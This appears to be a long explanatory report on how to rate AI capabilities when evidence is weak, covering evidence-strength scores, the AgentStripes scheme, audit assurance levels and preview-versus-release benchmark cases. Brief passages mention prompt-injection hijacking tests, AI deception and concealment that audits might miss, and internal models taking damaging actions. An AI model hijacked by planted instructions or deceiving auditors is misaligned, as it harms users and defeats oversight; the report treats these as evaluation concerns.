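A flat discount is easy to apply and explain, and some schemes refine it into graded credits for different strengths of evidence. But a flat discount treats careful and careless developers alike. If the discount is ten points, a developer whose claims are always accurate loses ten, while one that exaggerates by 20 still gains ten. Developers who know about the discount also have a reason to exaggerate by at least that much. The size of the discount needs justification too, and the industry's average gap between claimed and independently measured results is a better basis than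 a round number.

Giving full credit with a label is the most accurate way to record what the developer claimed, because it leaves the number unchanged. This works well in a catalogue of claims, but in a ranking it puts Birch first regardless of the label. People also tend to drop labels when they copy the numbers into another document, so the layout of the published table matters.

Refusing to list the claim extends "no evidence, no credit" to untested claims, and it suits essential requirements for the same reasons. In a general comparison, it discards information, because a detailed result from a developer with a good record is more informative than no result. On specialised tasks, it could leave almost every cell without a score. A rater who adopts this rule should still code Birch as "unverified", because "unknown" would hide that a claim exists.

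The most useful table has the developer's claim in one column and the adjusted score with its range in another. Birch is still coded "unverified", just as a capability with an estimated score is still coded "unknown". The city would do better to test Birch on the same 200 planted overcharges that the laboratory used for Alder than to rely on any of the four treatments.

### What makes an outside test independent

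Whether a claim counts as independently tested depends on how much freedom the tester had. The most discussed condition is access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

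AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

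Even full access to a system wouldn't by itself verify a developer's results. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes the two, and raters should apply that distinction literally. Evaluators can spend months inside a company without testing the capability in question, or test it and be unable to publish the result. If Birch's developer announces that outside experts have examined the product, the city learns something about the developer's openness, but the entry for invoices should stay "unverified" until there is a test result.

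Funding is harder to judge, because somebody has to pay for testing. The open letter doesn't forbid payment by the company under evaluation, but it rules out ownership or control by that company, other significant business with it, and any payment that depends on the findings. Some evaluators go further. AVERI, a research institute that audits AI companies, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

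FrontierMath shows why a benchmark's funding and the terms attached to it both matter. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems, as Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, where it also admitted that it hadn't communicated clearly enough about the relationship. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's score, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch AI kept a separate set private so it could still test models independently. About three months later, Epoch AI published a result for o3 that was less than half the score OpenAI had claimed. The funding evidently didn't prevent an unwelcome finding, but a rater could be confident of that only because Epoch AI had kept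 some problems private and was free to publish.

The right to publish is therefore as important as the money. If a company can block unfavourable reports, the public sees a selection of the best outside results, which is biased upward in the same way as a developer's own choice among 27 versions. The letter proposes that companies be allowed to redact findings only temporarily and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It also calls for protection against lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, since an evaluator that expects to lose its income may soften its conclusions without being asked.

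The choice of tests gets less attention, but it can undermine a study that meets all the other conditions. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit each model to an outside auditor at least a week before release and tell the auditor which evaluations to run. The auditor would commit to publishing the results at launch, and could report one score with the company's own tools and another with a standard setup. This would remove several causes of disagreement, but the company would still choose the tests, so it could leave out any benchmark on which it expected to do badly. The results would be independent evidence only about the capabilities tested. For Alder, the city should find out whether the laboratory or the developer decided which 200 overcharges to plant.

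## Combining a rating with the strength of its evidence

The city can keep Birch's score and the source of that score in separate columns. Some schemes merge the two, so that weak evidence lowers the score. AgentStripes, a scheme from October 2026, is a good one to study because its designers published the formulas, a worked example and a trial.

### What AgentStripes rates

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how safely and reliably developers have built an AI agent, not how well it does its tasks. An agent that finds every overcharge could still get a low rating because it can pay suppliers without anyone's approval. All five authors work at the company Algen.AI. They chose the scheme's settings by their own judgement and haven't calibrated them against real failures, so nobody knows yet whether agents with better ratings go wrong less often. A rater could use the same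 arithmetic to rate task ability.

The scheme's 40 items are called capabilities, but most are safeguards or good engineering practices. For example, one item requires a limit on how long a run can continue, and another requires that the published code contain no passwords. The scheme assigns a single released version of an agent a level from 0 to 7 stripes.

### How the score works

The assessor gives each item two grades, a rating and an evidence level. The rating *r* is 0 if the safeguard is absent, 1 if basic, 2 if adequate and 3 if strong. The evidence level describes the basis for the rating, and each level has a credit *e*.

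| Evidence level | Source of the evidence | Credit *e* |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None that anyone could assess | 0.00 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can re-run | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor's own tests | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests independent of both the developer and the assessor | 1.00 |

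The rating is the median from three language models acting as judges. The evidence level depends on where their supporting quotes come from, not on the judges' own choice. A sentence in the manual is E1, and a line of the program is E2. For three items, such as fixing the versions of outside software, the code is the only thing to check, so code is scored 0.90 instead of 0.70. Evidence from runs has to meet minimum standards. For instance, to show that instructions hidden in a document can't hijack the agent, a tester has to run at least 20 attacks that the developer hasn't seen, at least five times each, and the agent fails if it takes a single harmful action.

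The credit for an item is

c = (r/3) × e

An adequate approval step that the judges found in the code earns (2/3) × 0.70 = 0.47. The total score is a weighted average of these credits on a scale from 0 to 100:

S = 100 × Σwc / Σw

The weight *w* is 3, 2 or 1, depending on how much harm a weakness in that item could do. Every 12.5 points adds one stripe.

### Items without a rating

AgentStripes distinguishes three situations. A safeguard that the evidence shows is absent gets a rating of 0, which lowers the score. An unassessed safeguard has no rating, either because the judges couldn't find the evidence or because fewer than two of them gave an acceptable rating. The calculation excludes items that don't apply, such as code isolation for an agent that never runs code.

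The current version is inconsistent with its own rule in one place. An agent that can't take consequential actions, such as making a payment, gets an "adequate" for controlling them. Naik and colleagues plan to mark this item "not applicable" in the next version, which is clearly right, since the agent has no such control to rate.

The scheme calculates the score twice, once leaving out unassessed items and once counting them as zero, and reports both scores along with the coverage. The main figure is normally the score that leaves them out, but it is the one that counts them as zero when coverage is below 70 percent or fewer than 20 items count.

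The paper's example uses ten items for an invented agent. Items I and J are "emerging" practices, which count only if they raise the score.

| Item | Weight | Rating | Evidence | Credit *c* | Weight × credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | Code | 0.467 | 1.400 |
| B | 3 | 3 | Code | 0.700 | 2.100 |
| C | 2 | 2 | Documentation | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| D | 2 | 1 | Code | 0.233 | 0.467 |
| E | 2 | 3 | Code | 0.700 | 1.400 |
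| F | 1 | 2 | Code (credit 0.90) | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| G | 1 | 1 | Documentation | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| H | 1 | Unassessed | | | |
| I (emerging) | 2 | 3 | Code | 0.700 | 1.400 |
| J (emerging) | 2 | 1 | Documentation | 0.167 | Left out |

Items A to G add up to 6.8 out of a possible 14, an average of 0.486. Item I is above that average, so it is included, which brings the total to 8.2 out of 16, or 51.25 points. Item J is left out because it is below the average. If H counts as zero, its weight is added to the denominator and the score is 8.2/17, or 48.24. The paper reports the range as 48.24 to 51.25.

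The upper figure isn't the highest score the agent could have, because leaving H out has the same effect as giving it the agent's average score on the other items. If an independent test found that H was strong, the score would be 9.2/17, or 54.1. Leaving out one item of low weight makes little difference, but if a quarter of the items were unassessed, the published range could be far too narrow.

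The rule for emerging practices is also generous. With H left out, the agent scores 51.25 because only the good one of I and J counts. It would score 47.4 if both counted and 48.6 if neither did.

### Minimum requirements

In an average, strong items make up for weak ones. An agent with excellent documentation and no limit on its spending could score well, so AgentStripes adds minimum requirements that no other strength can offset.

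- **Basics:** Four items, including a documented purpose and instructions for running the agent, need a rating of at least 1. Otherwise the agent gets 0 stripes.
- **Safety:** Up to six items, such as approval for consequential actions, need at least 2. Otherwise the agent gets no more than one stripe.
- **Demonstration:** An agent gets more than two stripes only if tests have shown its safety behaviours in actual runs. The developer's runs allow up to four stripes, a re-runnable suite or the assessor's tests up to six, and independent tests all seven.

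The final level is the level the score earns or the lowest of these limits, whichever is lower. The invented agent's score earns three or four stripes, depending on H. Even if the agent meets the other requirements, it gets only two stripes, because nobody has shown its safety behaviours in a run.

When an unassessed item makes it unclear whether a requirement is met, the scheme calculates the level twice, once counting the item as failed and once ignoring it. It reports the results as a range, with the lower level as the main result. If H were one of the safety items, the agent's level would be "1, range 1 to 2".

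The next version will record why an item has no rating. If the judges never saw the relevant file, the requirement will stay open. If automatic tools searched the release and didn't find the safeguard, the requirement will count as failed. This is an improvement, since a limit of the assessment shouldn't count against the product. But a search of the agent's code could easily miss a safeguard that exists, because the scheme's definition includes safeguards provided by the platform on which a company runs the agent. The rule would be worse for task ability, because developers don't write a line of code for each thing a model can do.

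### The trial on 30 agents

Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public code repositories, all popular agent projects written mainly in Python. The judges were Claude models, and no human checked their ratings. Nobody ran the agents for these ratings, so no rating could get more than two stripes.

Only 18 of the 30 received a definite level, 17 with one stripe and one with two. The other 12 stayed undetermined, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. The cause was the limited packet of files that the judges received for each project. A packet held at most 90,000 characters, and the median packet contained 11 files, while the median project had more than 130. In all 22 gaps in the items needed for the minimum requirements, the judges who abstained named material that was in the release but not in their packet.

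The main results don't show this. They list nine agents at zero stripes, although the judges didn't rate any of the basic items absent. Under an earlier rule, which ignored unassessed items when checking the requirements, the same ratings put no agent at zero, 26 at one stripe and four at two. The team changed the rule after seeing those results. The new rule is more cautious, but anyone who copies the main figure without its range will present missing files as evidence of bad engineering.

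The levels were repeatable only when the evidence stayed the same. A second panel of judges read the same packets and reached the same level for 27 of the 30 agents. For 22 agents, the team could also compare panels whose packets came from different versions of its software. Only 11 of those levels matched, which is no better than chance. Where both panels had rated an item, their ratings still agreed well. The levels differed because one panel could rate items that the other couldn't. The usual agreement statistic skips such items, so a scheme can show excellent agreement between its raters and still produce unstable results.

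Some safety ratings were unreliable even within one panel. When one judge rated an agent's error handling below adequate, another judge of the same agent agreed only about a quarter of the time. A below-adequate rating like this can keep an agent at one stripe.

Agents with higher coverage also scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean that the two orders were identical). Part of this is automatic, because four agents had low coverage and their unassessed items counted as zero. With those items left out for every agent, the correlation was still 0.53. Well-built projects may be better organised, so judges can find more in them, or some projects may have got a more helpful packet. The trial can't separate these two explanations. In any table where scores rise with coverage, the scores may partly measure how easy each system was to document.

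### What multiplying does to a rating

The formula gives the following credits. The last column applies to the assessor's own tests as well as to independent ones.

| Rating | Documentation | Code | Developer's runs | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (1) | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Adequate (2) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Strong (3) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 0.50, while an adequate one that the judges found in the code scores 0.47. A developer can therefore score higher by describing a strong safeguard than by building an adequate one. Similarly, a strong safeguard found in the code (0.70) outscores an adequate one that independent testers have confirmed (0.67). An adequate safeguard that appears only in the documentation and a basic one that passed independent tests both score 0.33, although a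 buyer would want to respond to them differently.

Naik and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report the ratings and the evidence separately beside the score. They also say that the credits only rank kinds of evidence and aren't probabilities, which undercuts the formula. If 0.70 means only "better than documentation and worse than a run", then 0.60 or 0.80 would be equally justified, and with 0.80 the adequate safeguard in the code would score 0.53 and rank higher.

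Multiplying the rating by *e* would make sense if *e* were the chance that the safeguard works as rated and the safeguard were otherwise worthless. In effect, a credit of 0.50 treats half of the safeguard as missing. For Birch, multiplying the developer's 90 percent by the documentation credit of 0.50 gives 45 percent, whereas the developer's record of past claims gave an estimate of 84 percent. If the developer handed over logs of its test runs and they passed the integrity checks, the product would rise to 76.5 percent, although Birch would find the same number of overcharges as before.

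Taking the smaller of r/3 and *e* removes the worst reversal. The strong but only documented mechanism still scores 0.50, and the adequate one in the code now scores 0.67. But an adequate mechanism that independent testers have confirmed also scores 0.67, so the better evidence doesn't raise its score. In the trial, this rule raised the average score by 14 points and changed one agent's level.

The choice of credits generally made little difference to the levels. The team varied the credits, the weights and a few other settings at random 2,000 times, and the final level never changed for more than one agent. Lowering the safety requirement from "adequate" to "basic" changed the level of 13 agents. People who design such a scheme should probably spend less time on the credits and more on the minimum requirements.

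Those requirements also have a weakness, because the basics and safety checks use only the rating and not the strength of the evidence behind it. Of the 22 agents that met the basic requirements, 20 did so with at least one item that the judges knew only from documentation. The discount for weak evidence therefore applies to the average, which hardly affects the level, but not to the checks that decide the level. The planned version would require evidence from code for nearly all of these items, which would change 12 of the 30 levels.

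Multiplying a rating by the strength of its evidence gives developers a good reason to produce evidence, because the score rises when they document a safeguard, again when they show the code, and again when they submit to a test. But it is a poor way to estimate how good a system is, and a buyer who sees only the combined score can't tell whether the developer should improve the system or just test it.

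### Two separate scales

Governments had to deal with the same problem when they began to certify the security of computer products. The standard they use, Common Criteria (2022), keeps what a product does apart from how thoroughly someone has checked it. One part of the standard lists security functions that a product may claim, and another lists ways of checking them. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, then set how much checking the evaluators do. (SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, lists a newer edition of the part that defines the levels.)

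At EAL1, evaluators test the product against its specification, examine its guidance documents and search public sources for possible weaknesses. This takes little money and no help from the developer, and it provides evidence that the product works as its documentation describes. Higher levels add deeper analysis of the design and harder attempts to break in, up to a formally verified design at EAL7. A developer may add checks to a level but can't claim a level with any of its checks missing, such as EAL4 without the vulnerability analysis.

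A product at EAL7 isn't necessarily more secure than one at EAL2. The EAL7 product might have a single simple function that evaluators checked exhaustively, while the EAL2 product has many useful protections that they checked less thoroughly. Buyers who treat the level as a security grade will misread it, and readers could make the same mistake with any evidence scale shown beside a rating.

With two scales, one product clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Alder has the better evidence and Birch the higher score, so what the city knows doesn't put either one ahead. The city can add its own rule, such as "at least 75 percent in an independent test", which Alder passes and Birch doesn't yet. A buyer with less to lose could start with Birch and watch the results. Separate scales suit any table whose readers have different needs, and they should be the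 default for comparing capabilities.

### Letting the weakest part decide

A merged score can also be based on the weakest part instead of an average. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for reviews of how an organisation builds and runs an AI system. Reviewers interview the people involved and examine data, code and test results. They grade 41 topics across five stages, from the original purpose to monitoring after launch. Each topic gets separate grades for process and outcome, from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading").

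Each stage then gets one of four ratings:

| Stage rating | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 1: inadequate access | Reviewers can't grade at least one topic because they lack access |
| 2: below baseline expectations | They can grade everything, and the lowest grade is 1 |
| 3: meets the baseline but not best practice | They can grade everything, and the lowest grade is 2 |
| 4: meets best practice | Every grade is 3 or 4 |

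The system's overall rating is the lowest of its stage ratings, so one topic that the reviewers couldn't examine is enough to give the whole system a 1.

The rule is strict because reviewers need two grades for each of 41 topics, or 82 in all. If they had a 98 percent chance of getting the access needed for each grade, and the chances were independent, they would get all of it only 19 percent of the time. The first trials also suggest that the rule is strict. Kim and colleagues interviewed people who worked on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on a housing assistance tool at a public agency, but collected no data, performance figures or documentation in either case. If they had lacked access to that material, they would have had to give both systems a 1 under their own rule. They present the trials as early tests of whether the method is usable, and such evidence can't support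 a stronger claim.

A more serious flaw is that a rating of 1 can hide a known failure. Suppose reviewers find that a company tested its system badly, and the company also refuses to show them its training data. The overall rating is 1, "inadequate access", and the bad testing appears only in the details of the report. A company that expects a 2 might prefer a 1, because readers could mistake it for a paperwork problem. Shintani's scheme for teaching materials avoids this because a known failure determines the result regardless of what remains unknown. A weakest-part rule for capabilities should likewise report any known failure first, then any requirement that is still open.

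With that change, the rule works well for deciding whether to approve a system when a single weak part could cause serious harm. It suits the city's few essential requirements, such as never paying an invoice without approval. It would not help rank products on 30 desirable features, because almost every product would have at least one unknown and most would get the same rating.

### Grading the audit itself

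*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. A level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated effort to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
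| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months or longer | Some model internals, samples of test logs, and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception, and compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus short-notice inspections and checks of the hardware | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

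The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

For someone who rates capabilities, the largest step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they re-run a sample of the company's evaluations, look for cherry-picked results, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. A developer's score that passes these checks is much stronger evidence than one from a system card that only mentions an outside evaluator.

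These levels are best for high-stakes claims, where a reader needs to know whether an audit could have caught a lie or only a mistake. They would be far too expensive for an invoice checker, but the city can copy the last column of the table for free by writing next to Alder's 81 percent what the laboratory could have missed. For example, the laboratory may have been unable to tell whether Alder's developer gave it the ordinary version of the product.

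*Frontier AI Auditing* is also tougher than the other schemes on companies that withhold access. AgentStripes would report a range, and Kim and colleagues would give a rating for inadequate access. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. They would assume that the system lacks a useful capability or has a dangerous one. This suits a company that has agreed to an audit and knows exactly what the auditors want to see, but not Cedar's developer, which may never have read the city's email.

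## Rating capabilities that are still in development

Suppose Cedar's developer finally answers the city's email, saying that Cedar 4 will replace Cedar 3.1 next spring and will check invoices against contracts. The city still can't score that capability, because it has only a promise and a rough date.

### Five states of development

An unfinished capability may be only a plan, or the first customers may already be using it. The table lists five states of development and the most a rater can defend in each.

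| State | Who can test it | Defensible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside | No score |
| Shown in a demonstration | Outsiders can watch, but the developer usually picks the task | No score, with a note of what the system did |
| In internal use | The developer's staff, and outsiders with special permission | The developer's score, marked unverified, or an outsider's published score |
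| In limited preview | Selected customers and testers, if the terms allow it | A score for the preview version, with an end date |
| Generally available | Anyone who buys or downloads it | An ordinary rating |

A demonstration shows that the system succeeded at least once, which is weak evidence. If Cedar 4 catches a certain overcharge only 10 percent of the time and the developer films 20 attempts, the developer has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of recording at least one success to show. A live demonstration on an invoice the city brings is more convincing, but one invoice isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

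The state applies to one capability in one version, not to the whole product. Cedar 3.1 could be on general sale while its invoice checker is still on trial with ten customers. Companies also use the labels loosely. When Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that it was "previewing" a third, Llama 4 Behemoth (announcement quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*). If nobody outside the company can use a "previewed" model, the rater should enter it as "announced".

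A capability's status can change within days, so the recorded status needs a date. According to OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying users were due to get access over the following days.

### No credit for promised features

A rating of current capabilities should credit only what the rated version does, and development status should have its own column. Suppose one product has eight of ten required features, while a rival has six and promises the other four. A rater who gives half a point for each promised feature scores both products at 8, but a buyer who picks the rival gets six features and may never get the rest. Partial credit also rewards developers for promising more, which takes almost no effort.

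This rule only prevents the promise of Cedar 4 from raising the score of Cedar 3.1. If the city's contract starts next summer and runs for five years, the city will be using Cedar 4 and has good reason to care more about that version. It can give Cedar 4 its own row, marked "announced", and ask for the right to cancel if the release fails the city's test.

Even a generally available model may have scores from a different configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. In another test, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training to see how well the model could run a covert influence operation. Testing this way is sensible because safeguards can hide dangerous abilities. A buyer's table should list such results under the variant that produced them.

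### How MLPerf handles unfinished systems

The computing industry has dealt with this problem for years. The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons accepts results for hardware that nobody can buy yet. It records each entry's status separately from its speed and sorts the published results into categories.

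| Category | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The system has a price and at least one outside customer, the public can see that it is on offer, and others can get it without special approval | None |
| Preview | The system isn't available yet, but the company commits to entering it as Available by a deadline | MLPerf marks the result as invalid if the company doesn't deliver |
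| Research, development or internal (RDI) | The system meets neither condition | The company must wait before it can enter the same components as Available |

The deadline for a preview is the next submission round or the first round after 140 days, whichever is later. For the round submitted on 5 August 2022, the 140 days end on 23 December. The company must then match or beat its preview result, allowing for noise, on every previewed benchmark that is still comparable. A system submitted on time therefore also loses its preview result if it runs slower.

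Two restrictions make the rule harder to abuse. A preview system may use unreleased software only where new hardware needs it, so a company can't pair an old chip with experimental code and call the result a preview. RDI components can't enter as Available until the round after next or until 221 days have passed, whichever is later. Without that wait, a company about to launch a chip could choose RDI, publish an impressive number and avoid the commitment that comes with a preview.

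Nvidia entered its H100 chip in the preview category in 2022. HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference* (2022) reported that the H100 was up to 4.5 times faster than systems with the A100, which was already on sale. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow such comparisons but require the text, table or figure to identify any difference in category. The guidelines' example compares one company's RDI system with another's available product and names both categories in the same sentence.

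A capability rater can copy most of this, especially the separate field and the penalty for missing the deadline. The "match or beat" condition is harder to transfer because speed is a fairly simple quantity, while tuning a language model for release may make it better at conversation and worse at puzzles. The rater therefore has to check each capability again.

### Readiness levels

Engineers often describe unfinished technology with readiness levels. NASA's scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed only the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked in actual missions. These levels measure a system's maturity but not who has access to it. A model that a company's staff use every day may be as mature as the one it sells, but outsiders can test only the one for sale, so a rater who depends on public evidence needs to know about access first.

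*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses a shorter scale to rate 20 ways of overseeing AI models while they run, such as monitoring their written reasoning.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1: currently deployable | A major provider uses the underlying commercial technology in production |
| 2: near-term | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling up, roughly 2 to 3 years |
| 3: requires R&D | Key components are missing, roughly 5 to 10 years |
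| 4: speculative | The idea exists only in academic work |

The underlying technology for 15 of the 20 tools is in production today, but Ansari assesses robustness separately and finds none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

The definition of a 1 would be too generous for a product comparison because it covers the underlying technology rather than the finished tool. Cedar 3.1 may already read invoices and contracts. A rater who counted those abilities could call invoice checking "currently deployable", although no version of Cedar has compared an invoice with a contract for a customer. Ratings 2 and 3 also contain forecasts, so they go out of date even if nobody makes a mistake.

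Ansari gives a mechanism the less ready of two ratings when the evidence doesn't settle which one fits, and this rule is worth adopting. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with the original rating on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. The sample is small, but the result suggests that raters can disagree even with four written definitions.

### The o3 preview and the released o3

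OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case in which a preview score didn't carry over to the product. ARC Prize tested both the preview and the released model on ARC-AGI-1, its first set of abstract puzzles. It published the preview scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the later ones in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
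| o3 preview, December 2024 | Low computing budget | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | High computing budget (172 times as much) | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High reasoning | No official score |

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had less computing power for each problem, could also handle images, and had extra tuning for chat and other products. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but hadn't trained the released model directly on the puzzles. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the published results aren't enough to separate their effects. The preview's scores were accurate for that model but were a poor predictor of how the released model would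 perform.

At high reasoning, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82 percent of those answers were right. That is about 30 correct answers, so the full score could be anywhere from about 30 to 93 percent, depending on the 63 unanswered tasks. ARC Prize noticed that the tasks that came back first were easier and left the 82 percent off its leaderboard.

ARC Prize added a notice to the December post on the day of the release and published results for the new version six days later. Before the release, it had kept o3 labelled as a preview on its leaderboard because OpenAI hadn't announced a price, as co-founder Mike Knoop explained in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize publishes results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the public release, and sponsors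 can't delay them further. The policy doesn't require the developer to confirm whether the tested and released versions are the same, a requirement that would have helped readers most in o3's case.

### The experimental Llama 4

The substitution was less visible in the Llama 4 case. Meta's announcement credited Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, but "an experimental chat version" had earned that score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

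Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't expressly forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But nothing in the entry indicated that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised.

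LMArena's (2025) policy, published on 27 May, limited the leaderboard to publicly available models. Developers could still test unreleased models under anonymous labels, but they got the results privately. If more than ten models had been tested this way at the same time, LMArena marked the scores as "provisional" until it had 2,000 votes cast after the release.

The site, now called Arena, has since relaxed one part of this policy and tightened others. In its version of 30 April 2026, Arena (2026) allows a model onto the leaderboard before its full release if visitors to the site can already use it and several other conditions hold:

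- The developer confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.
- The developer publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks of the score.
- The score stays "preliminary" until the official release.
- Arena removes the model if the developer misses the deadline or releases something different.

Any model that a developer tested anonymously before release now also starts with a preliminary score, no matter how many others were in testing. The written confirmation is the best of these changes, because outsiders can rarely tell two versions of a model apart. It would have forced Meta to either enter the downloadable Maverick or make a false statement.

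Arena still lets developers test several variants privately and choose the top scorer, so chance can inflate the published score. New votes after release partly correct this.

### GPT-6 Astra's changing figures

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a milder case, because the two main scores came from the same model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that runs the test) and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing long conversations. ARC Prize published both figures on launch day, labelled by harness. Many people then compared the 99.9 percent with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent.

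OpenAI also changed five figures in its announcement on the afternoon of the launch. The published hallucination rate for Astra (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2 to 2 percent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by Fortune. OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint (a saved state of the model), the harness and the run, and that the corrected figures were its best estimate of what users would get. That may be true, but a few points make a large difference to a rate of 4 percent. A rater who copies a launch-day figure should record the time as well as the date, and check the page again a week later.

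### Models that stay inside the company

Companies also use models they haven't released, and public tables omit most of them. The AI Agent Index excludes them. Epoch AI reports its own test runs only for models it can run itself, so it has none for models used only internally, such as Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher when they were current.

A public table understates what the best AI systems can do, sometimes by a wide margin. OpenAI said on its launch page that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so the company had a capable version before the public did. The day before the launch, a table of released OpenAI models would have listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while Astra would score 62.7 percent under the same conditions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how good Astra was a few months before its launch, so these figures can't show how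 far the public record usually lags.

The main argument for listing internal models as "in development" is that a government that plans around the best released model may prepare for the wrong level of ability. An internal model can also cause harm before release, for example if someone steals it or it takes damaging actions on the company's own network. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the internal deployment of the two models it covers, which is some recognition that this stage needs its own assessment.

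The argument against listing capabilities still in development is that outsiders have almost no way to check the entries. The developer decides whether to mention a model, which results to give and when. A list built from such statements would favor companies that say more about their unreleased models, and a model could change before release, as o3 did. Access for outside testers may eventually make the entries more reliable. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms for access. Agreements with METR and three other assessors followed in November, but checking an entry still requires published results about that particular model.

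The city can't buy internal models, so its table should leave them out. A table about the state of AI should include them, but in a separate, unranked list that gives the source of each claim and marks any developer's score as unverified. The highest entry in the main ranking should carry the label "best publicly tested", because internal models may be more capable.

### When a preview rating should lapse

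A preview rating describes a version that the developer intends to replace, so it needs an end date from the start. Existing limits differ widely. Arena's two-week limit would have ended the o3 preview's 20 December 2024 score on 3 January 2025. MLPerf's 140-day limit would have kept it valid until 9 May, more than three weeks after OpenAI released a different version of o3. Buyers were most likely to misread the old score in those weeks, so a rater should also end a preview rating when the product comes out.

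There is no accepted standard for capability ratings, but a preview rating should lapse on the earliest of these dates:

- The day the developer releases the product
- The release date the developer promised, if it passes without a release
- The day the developer changes the preview or withdraws access to it
- 90 days after the test

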